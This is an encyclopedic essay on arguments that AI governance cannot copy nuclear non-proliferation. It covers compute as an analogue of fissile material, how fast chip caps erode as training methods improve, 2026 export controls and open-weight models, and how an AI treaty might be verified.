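# Arguments That AI Is Unlike Nuclear Weapons

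## What nuclear control depends on, and why people compare AI with it

The nuclear analogy compares artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear technology. Some people use it to describe how dangerous advanced AI could become. Others use it to argue for a particular way of governing AI, usually one that governments first developed for the atomic bomb. The analogy became common in AI policy in 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies took it up, and specialists in nuclear policy were objecting within months. Their usual objection is that nuclear control works because of certain facts about nuclear technology that do not hold for AI.

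### How nuclear control works

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to get. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Raising that share, which is called enrichment, means separating atoms that are chemically almost identical. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90% or more. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state that wants it for a bomb has to separate it from the spent fuel, which is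 called reprocessing.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that guarding knowledge was never a promising way to control nuclear weapons. Before the first test in July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists already understood that the bomb had no essential "secret", because the physics would spread. Control came to depend on the material, since a determined state that worked out a design would still need it to build a bomb.

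The political half of the system is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. In return, as Panda describes the bargain, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, with checks on how they use it, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to work toward disarmament.

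The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, before the NPT, carries out the checks. Each non-nuclear member of the treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement, which lets the agency verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The five weapon states don't have to, but they have voluntary arrangements covering selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items.

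The method resembles an auditor's stock-take. The operator of a plant takes the nuclear material it held at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors check the books against their own measurements, and some gap is normal because no measurement is exact. They also seal containers, install surveillance equipment and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. They have to allow for cheating, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some of the methods, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

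The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should cause concern. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made: 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, which are the minimum amounts needed for a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, and uses those estimates to set how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a theft.

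| Material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Nuclear control depends on fissile material, which every bomb requires, few can make, and inspectors can weigh against an amount fixed in advance. It also depends on politics. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would have controlled fissile raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused. Uranium was just as easy to weigh in 1946 as in 1968. One common reading is that agreement had become possible by 1968 because each superpower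 could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, observes that states ended up with the tools they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

### Who makes the comparison, and what they want from it

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA before the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology. The same month, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than human experts. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), would be subject to an international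 authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Weaker models would not need licences or audits. The three suggested tracking compute and energy use to find out who had crossed the threshold, and this part of the proposal relies most on the nuclear precedent.

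The authority OpenAI proposed would also need more power than the IAEA has. The IAEA carries out full inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the nuclear-weapon states choose what to let it inspect. OpenAI's authority would inspect the leading AI developers, which are in the United States and China, the counterparts of the nuclear-weapon states in this analogy. In this respect, the proposal is closer to the Baruch Plan, which failed in 1946, than to the IAEA, which opened in 1957.

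Altman still compares his proposal to the IAEA, but he has changed some of what he proposes. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argued in the Financial Times in July 2026 for an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. This borrows at least as much from the NPT, which offers countries benefits in exchange for restraint, as from the IAEA's inspections.

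Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been a less committed supporter. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that he would start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which produces scientific reports. He wanted this followed by an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps "one day" a counterpart to the IAEA "which actually audits these things". He added that none of the regulatory analogies was "directly applicable" to AI, which Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) also reported.

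The plan that Hassabis published in July 2026 is modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and might later have to pass the proposed body's tests before deploying them in the US market. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), Hassabis had likened this body to the IAEA in conversations with his peers. He seems to take little from the nuclear case beyond the idea of checks by outside experts.

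In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2023) used the nuclear comparison to examine how enemies learn to restrain themselves. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" even as they raced each other for decades. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb or terrorists to steal one, and once each could destroy the other, both had reason to avoid war. They judged that in 2023 only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated AI models, which gave the two governments a brief opportunity to set limits. Kissinger and Allison urged Presidents Biden and Xi to meet, with a group of scientists from both countries to advise them, and hoped for an agency "comparable to" the IAEA in the longer run.

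They wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are "at least as significant as the ...". Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas governments led the work on the bomb. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. It also spreads too fast for negotiations that last decades. They dismissed several proposals of that year, including Elon Musk's six-month pause and Gary Marcus's global governing body, as repeats of nuclear-era schemes that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. It is a little odd, then, that the essay ends by calling for an international agency. The two positions are consistent only if the new agency is as lenient with the leading powers as the IAEA is.

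In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the IAEA's institutional design. They credit the agency's success to its centralised structure, a secretariat partly insulated from politics, and the combination of technical skill and political function in one body. As an example of its independence, they cite Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted the United States over Iraq before the UN Security Council in 2003 while he was head of the agency. They accept that AI and nuclear technology differ, but think the differences matter less for governance than critics suppose.

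### As dangerous as the bomb, or governable like the bomb

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often conflate the claim that AI is, or may become, as dangerous as nuclear weapons with the claim that states can govern AI the way they govern nuclear technology.

The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 makes only the claim about danger. Its single sentence placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Hope or horror?* (Milmo, 2023) reported that hundreds of people signed it, including Hassabis, but signing did not mean endorsing an agency, a treaty or an inspection. *National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) also starts from the scale of harm, treating nuclear weapons as the most recent earlier case in which people tried to manage a technology that gave governments the means to kill millions. OpenAI's proposal also depends on the second claim.

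Whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and whether it can be controlled like them are separate questions. In 1946 the ruins of Hiroshima were fresh evidence of what the bomb could do, and the Baruch Plan failed anyway. Control became workable through a scarce material and a political deal, neither of which follows from how many people a weapon can kill. So a person can sign the extinction statement and still think an IAEA for AI is hopeless. International control also doesn't require a threat of extinction. States have built international regimes for the telegraph and civil aviation, which posed no such threat, and Backovsky and Bryson's argument would still hold if AI turned out to be much less dangerous than a bomb.

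Objections to the claim about danger also need to be separated from objections to the claim about governance. Some critics reply that there is no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. This counts against the claim about danger and may weaken the political will to act, but it doesn't affect whether inspectors could check a limit on AI if states wanted one. The objection that nobody can weigh software applies only to the claim about governance.

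### The general defence

The broadest defence of the comparison involves conceding most of the differences that critics point out. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that discussed a nuclear case in too little depth, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed that existing treaties cover AI weapons.

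She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for instance, infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy will not buy an AI project much time for safety work.
- International security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence.
- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model.
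- Domestic safety regulation. Here the precedent is usually the nuclear power station, whose operator has to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level.

Hatz mainly finds that authors use the comparison in three ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. First, it supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state is deterred from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it expects rivals to attack its AI infrastructure. Second, it supplies warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's lesson that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Third, it widens the range of policies that people will discuss. Niels Bohr seriously proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and that precedent makes it at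 least respectable to discuss an international monopoly over compute.

This seems right, though some uses of the comparison are safer than others. Borrowing the vocabulary of deterrence is harmless, but recommending a policy on that basis requires a real likeness: threats against data centres must deter as threats against cities did. The Baruch warning carries over more easily because it depends only on governments still distrusting their rivals, whatever the technology. As for wider options, the early nuclear plans show that serious people once considered drastic measures, but not that such measures work, and the boldest were never tried. Hatz searched for authors who draw lessons from nuclear history, and such authors already think it has lessons, so her review is good evidence of what people use the comparison for but weaker evidence that it leads to good policy.

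Hatz herself limits the defence to three uses that do not require the close similarity "that direct policy transfer would demand". Copying the IAEA or the NPT would be a direct transfer, so it would require an AI counterpart to fissile material, a meaningful threshold, a way to inspect, and a bargain that both the leaders in AI and everyone else would accept. The Federation of American Scientists gathered more than 60 specialists in February 2026. They often compared AI with nuclear weapons but doubted that anyone could build a full AI equivalent of the non-proliferation system.

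Critics mainly target proposals of this kind. Divyansh Kaushik, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, and Rumtin Sepasspour object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Ian Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. Panda denies that compute can serve as the equivalent of fissile material. Klyman, Piliero, Sepasspour and Stewart all point to the role of private companies, as do Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) in *The AI Power Paradox*. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues cite disagreement about what the risks of AI are, and Sepasspour cites the speed and uncertainty of its development. Bill Drexel, Michael Depp and Matt Korda have also cautioned against modelling AI governance closely on nuclear governance. Other critics distrust the comparison itself because they think it creates hype or protects the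 companies and states already ahead.

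## Whether AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, scholars of military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no counterpart to fissile material. They say it lacks an "excludable" input, one that its holders can keep from everyone else.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel. Countries that sell nuclear materials supply them for power stations but refuse buyers who want to make weapons. This works only as long as refused buyers can't get the materials elsewhere. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, and a few firms dominate the production of advanced chips. But Horowitz and Kahn think a country refused chips has several ways around the refusal. It can buy smuggled chips, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling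 of Nvidia chips into China. Its own firms can learn to make chips, and the refusal gives them a strong commercial reason to try. Better algorithms can get the same result from fewer chips. And because a trained model is software, the country may be able to copy one instead of training its own.

Smuggling and domestic production are also problems for nuclear control. Pakistan built its own enrichment plant, and A. Q. Khan, who led that work, later ran a black market in enrichment equipment. The argument depends mostly on better algorithms and copying because, unlike smuggling and domestic production, they reduce or remove the need for the controlled good, which no amount of ingenuity can do for plutonium.

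Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept more of the comparison. They agree that advanced chips are a finite physical input needed to train any leading model, and that governments could use this to limit who builds such models. In their view, control fails later, when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the model and cheaply remove its safety training by training it a little further on harmful examples.

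### Chips as the scarce input

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using chips as the point of control. It compares compute with the other inputs to a model, data and algorithms, which cost almost nothing to copy once published. A chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one user is running it at full capacity. Inspectors can count chips and rate their speed, and the data centres that hold many of them are large and use a great deal of power.

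The supply chain is also very concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. TSMC, in Taiwan, relies on those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors used in data centres. Sastry and colleagues point out that the nuclear trade is less concentrated, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list. Controls on AI chips could also have little effect on ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

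They draw the comparison with uranium in an appendix. Chip factories and data centres turn raw materials into a trained model, much as miners and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material. They acknowledge that the match isn't exact. A chip performs the computation, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. A smuggled chip can therefore help train one model after another, whereas a stolen kilogram of plutonium goes into one bomb.

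Sastry and colleagues concede most of the critics' points. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards find them harder to detect. Countries under export controls will smuggle chips, rent them abroad, link larger numbers of weaker ones, and eventually build their own supply chain. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, and a model that could help design a pathogen might need as little.

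They also concede that releasing a model's weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. A leaked bomb design is of little use without the fissile material, but someone who downloads weights already has the trained model that the compute was needed to produce. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but then run on only a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Published weights are therefore less like a bomb design than like finished plutonium that anyone could copy for free.

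The claim for compute is therefore fairly modest, since controls can reach only the training of the largest models, and only for a limited time. Sastry and colleagues suggest viewing controls as a way to affect when and to whom an ability spreads, rather than whether it spreads. Horowitz and Kahn likewise accept that export controls delay the point at which competitors catch up. How long the delay lasts and whether it is worth the trouble remain in dispute.

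### How fast a cap on chips wears out

Suppose a rule forbids any project to hold more than 30,000 chips of a certain type, and that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 90,000 of them for three months. The rule blocks that model today. Now suppose better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability threefold each year. After one year the job takes 30,000 chips, which the rule allows, and after two years it takes 10,000, a ninth of the original number. In general:

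chips needed after *t* years = chips needed now ÷ (yearly improvement)^*t*

The plutonium needed for a bomb barely changes from one decade to the next, so inspectors can keep using the same 8 kg figure.

Threefold a year is a cautious rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives it from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, considers only the cheapest model yet to match each existing level of ability. That is arguably the right measure of how soon others can copy a known ability.

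| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Chips needed after two years (90,000 today) | Time until the 30,000 cap fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | Ho, low end | 22,500 | 19 months |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 10,000 | 12 months |
| 10× | Ho, best guess | 900 | 6 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 25 | 3 months |

The spread is wide because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon reach the top score on any benchmark, so few benchmarks provide a long series of results. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely. Even at the low end, a fixed cap in this example fails in under two years. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, accepts that they would have to keep lowering any threshold. He thinks they would probably also have to restrict some AI research, and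 that the approach would fail if a single consumer chip became enough to train a dangerous model.

A cap can still hold back the most advanced systems, because their lead comes partly from scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Methods also improve tenfold a year, so developers gain the equivalent of 50 times more compute annually. If every project had to stay at today's scale, only the gains from better methods would remain, and progress that now takes a year would take about 1.7 years. If methods improved threefold a year instead of tenfold, it would take about 2.5 years.

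A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Of an estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, a factor of 1,309 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, leaving less than a factor of three for everything else. If that is right, Horowitz and Kahn's point about algorithms is somewhat weaker, because developers needed more chips to get much of the improvement that is supposed to replace chips. But the experiments were small, and the figure comes from extrapolating them to runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho also credits much of the progress to better training data, including distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. A project under a cap could use distillation freely. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities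 for 3% of its training compute.

Whether such a delay is useful depends on the threat. A government worried about a rival's best system benefits from keeping that rival a step behind. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the cap only delays its arrival. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They offer this as another reason to drop the nuclear analogy, but it also makes it easier for chip controls to succeed. They can still work after last year's model gets out, as long as that model wasn't dangerous, whereas nuclear controls fail if even a 1945 design gets through.

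### What happened in 2026

Barnett notes that the size of the smuggling trade is hard to measure because smuggled chips lack the formal records that investigators would normally follow. For training, the total matters less than whether one buyer can gather enough chips for a large run. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. A buyer with 10,000 smuggled H100s would have less than 1% of that capacity, but would still reach the bottom of Barnett's range for training a leading model.

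Instead of smuggling American chips, Chinese companies could legally rent them in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department moved to stop this on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. An H100 rates just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model by Barnett's estimate. The rule counts linked data centres together. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,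 Brazil and Thailand, where the department sees a risk of diversion.

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is decent evidence against Horowitz and Kahn. If Moonshot could easily replace the rented chips with smuggled ones, Chinese ones or better software, losing them would not delay each major release by six months. However, this is only a forecast, given by anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect.

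A rival Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model. One of the sources blamed this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers have become a chokepoint of sorts, one that a search for AI's equivalent of uranium would have missed. However, Z.AI released a smaller model on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size, which is the kind of substitution Horowitz and Kahn had in mind.

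Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. That is a short gap by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union conducted its first nuclear test four years after the United States, and even that was considered alarmingly quick.

Wavering US commitment has weakened chip export controls as much as Chinese buyers' workarounds have. In January 2026, the Commerce Department moved from a presumption that it would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. However scarce the chips are, some will get through if the main country restricting them changes its policy within a year.

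The November rule repealed the export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. A day after the rule took effect, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees warned that removing the models later would take years and cost billions.

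Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese models shows how little a cartel could control. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. With no cross-border shipments or invoices to trace, a government would have to ask companies whether they have these models.

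Klyman and Piliero were right about this, and Sastry and colleagues had already conceded it. Chips are somewhat like a controlled material until someone publishes the model. Chip controls can therefore keep a dangerous ability scarce only if the developers who have it keep their weights secret and secure, and uranium controls don't depend on a comparable condition.

### Why so few states have the bomb

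Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in an essay in the magazine Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because most of the others weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Everyone else in this argument assumes that nuclear weapons stayed rare because fissile material did.

The early forecasts support him. Between 1949 and 1964, most classified and academic studies treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable because they assumed that any country able to build one would. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued a weapon, and American exports under the Atoms for Peace programme helped spread the technology. After India's test in 1974, the CIA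 listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build a bomb. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to do so, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Pakistan and North Korea were poor, which suggests that any state could get the material if it was willing to accept the hardship involved.

Robichaud gives several reasons why other countries didn't acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers protected allies on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. Exporters agreed which items they would sell only under safeguards, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made cheating riskier. Over time, most governments also came to see acquiring the bomb as disreputable.

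If Robichaud is right, AI's lack of a perfect chokepoint matters less than Horowitz and Kahn suppose, because nuclear control never had one either. But the supply of nuclear material and the demand for weapons are hard to separate. States decided against the bomb partly because getting the material was slow, expensive and likely to attract attention, and Robichaud himself calls plutonium and highly enriched uranium the limiting factor. He names compute as the most likely equivalent for AI.

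His explanation also suggests that advanced AI would be harder to renounce than the bomb, because a state would be giving up something its businesses want every day. States that renounced the bomb gave up a weapon they hoped never to use, and often got a superpower's protection in exchange. Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese models because they were cheap and worked, not out of strategic ambition.

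No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, and the choices of governments cannot explain why. Some groups surely wanted to, and they most likely failed because they couldn't get the fissile material. If someone publishes a model with comparably dangerous abilities, treaties and alliances may still restrain governments, but they will do little to stop a group that has downloaded the weights and owns a few chips.

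## Whether a limit on AI could be defined and checked

Even if the leading developers keep their weights secure, so that chip controls still serve a purpose, governments that wanted to limit AI by treaty would have to agree on what the treaty forbids and then check whether the others were obeying it.

### What a rule would forbid

Klyman and Piliero argue that a limit is easier to define for nuclear technology than for AI. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from its spent fuel, so an agreement can ban both and still allow the power station. The United States pursues similar arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero find no "mode" that separates peaceful AI from harmful AI in the same way. A system that helps scientists synthesise drugs could help a terrorist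 make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than people who contrast it with AI suggest. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, and the centrifuges that produce it can enrich it further for bombs. Western governments have argued with Iran for years over enrichment that Iran describes as peaceful. But inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample is. Testers can also measure whether an AI model can help someone make a neurotoxin, but that ability will often be the same one drug researchers are paying for.

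Horowitz and Kahn argue that a limit on AI would be hard to define and check because AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear weapons matter far more in world politics. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or military uses other than weapons, such as decision support. AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but so does having more physics PhDs, which nobody regulates like weapons.

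A rule for AI is also harder to write because AI's strategic value rises gradually. A state either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, so a treaty can ban having one. If each improved model is worth a little more than the last, there is no obvious place to put the limit, and a government just below it will be tempted to go slightly over. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" method to AI, because it argues that states are competing over industrial inputs such as chip factories, talent and energy.

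Horowitz and Kahn allow an exception for superintelligence. A breakthrough there might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, and whether one has it would then matter in much the same way as it does with nuclear weapons. They call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and do not discuss it further.

That exception covers many actual proposals. OpenAI designed its scheme for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while leaving today's applications available. Such a treaty doesn't have to separate peaceful uses from harmful ones, but it does have to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence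 takes.

Panda argues in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists that the IAEA could base its significant quantities on physics, but the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous depends on the data, training methods and system design, all of which keep changing. He also doubts that outsiders would know at once when a breakthrough had happened. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to detect. Even when American aircraft picked up radioactive traces from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon, and President Truman seems to have doubted it well after that.

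Many designs therefore restrict something that a monitor can observe, as a stand-in for the danger. The test case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. This threshold applies whatever the purpose of the run, and it will catch some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones. Daley accepts that it will become less reliable over time, both because better methods need fewer chips and because reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to declare.

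*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example, without endorsing it, of a rule that would require developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. Such a rule would target the danger more directly than a compute limit, and nobody would have to guess how much compute is dangerous. But inspectors would have to test the model, and developers guard their models much more closely than the number of chips they own.

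### Declaring and counting

In the newsletter *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) observe that AI writers often conflate two kinds of checking that nuclear specialists distinguish. The IAEA inspects inside a state to make sure that a civilian programme stays civilian. In arms control, rival governments check each other against negotiated limits, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes only with distant sensors. A limit on American and Chinese developers would need both at once, because somebody would have to audit commercial data centres as the IAEA audits reactors, and do it well enough to satisfy a hostile government.

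Nuclear checks start with a declaration, in which the operator lists its nuclear material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools and rated how feasible they were. The counterpart to the declaration is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a report.

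Some states voluntarily send trade data to the IAEA, and AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec rates expanded voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible, since it depends on their consent. It would be of little use against a company or government that wanted to cheat. Krawec also notes that nobody has set formal standards for verifying AI development, so even an inspector with full access would have no agreed benchmark.

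To check a declaration, auditors need an independent count. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, propose in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments make the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Auditors could then do for chips roughly what the IAEA does for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips sold − chips at declared sites − chips scrapped

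They would check the result against satellite images and electricity use. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML.

The count would have to be nearly complete, though. If auditors found 99% of 10 million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train a leading model even at the top of Barnett's range. To rule out a hidden stock of 10,000, they would have to find more than 99.9%.

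Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from measuring uranium. If they find uranium at 90%, they know that somebody has enriched it. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used only to answer customers' questions, so inspectors also need to know how the declared chips have been used.

### Letting inspectors in

Cryptography might, in principle, let a developer prove that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing how it trained the model. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show another party only the result. The second party can still be certain that the agreed program ran on the right data.

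Baker's optimism in 2023 was based on such mechanisms in the chips. Developers would worry about secrecy and cost, and governments would lack legal authority and precedents, but Baker argued that nuclear negotiators had overcome similar or worse problems. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspecting data centres would, by a rough calculation, cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA checks covered only research reactors before they spread to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

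All of this depended on someone developing chip checks that were private, secure and affordable, and three years later they aren't ready. Choussat and Khoja accept that the privacy-preserving tools available in the near term are not robust, and that a government could try to subvert them. Daley says it is still conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from a developer's secrets when the adversary is a state.

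Choussat and Khoja propose Whole-Lab Inspection, which wouldn't need the new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything. AI systems would help them search the files. Companies already record much of this for their own purposes, so giving inspectors access might be fairly simple. Inspection would also allow much more specific rules than a compute cap. For example, inspectors could enforce a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research autonomously, or a rule that a model may be trained further only for purposes such as safety and medicine.

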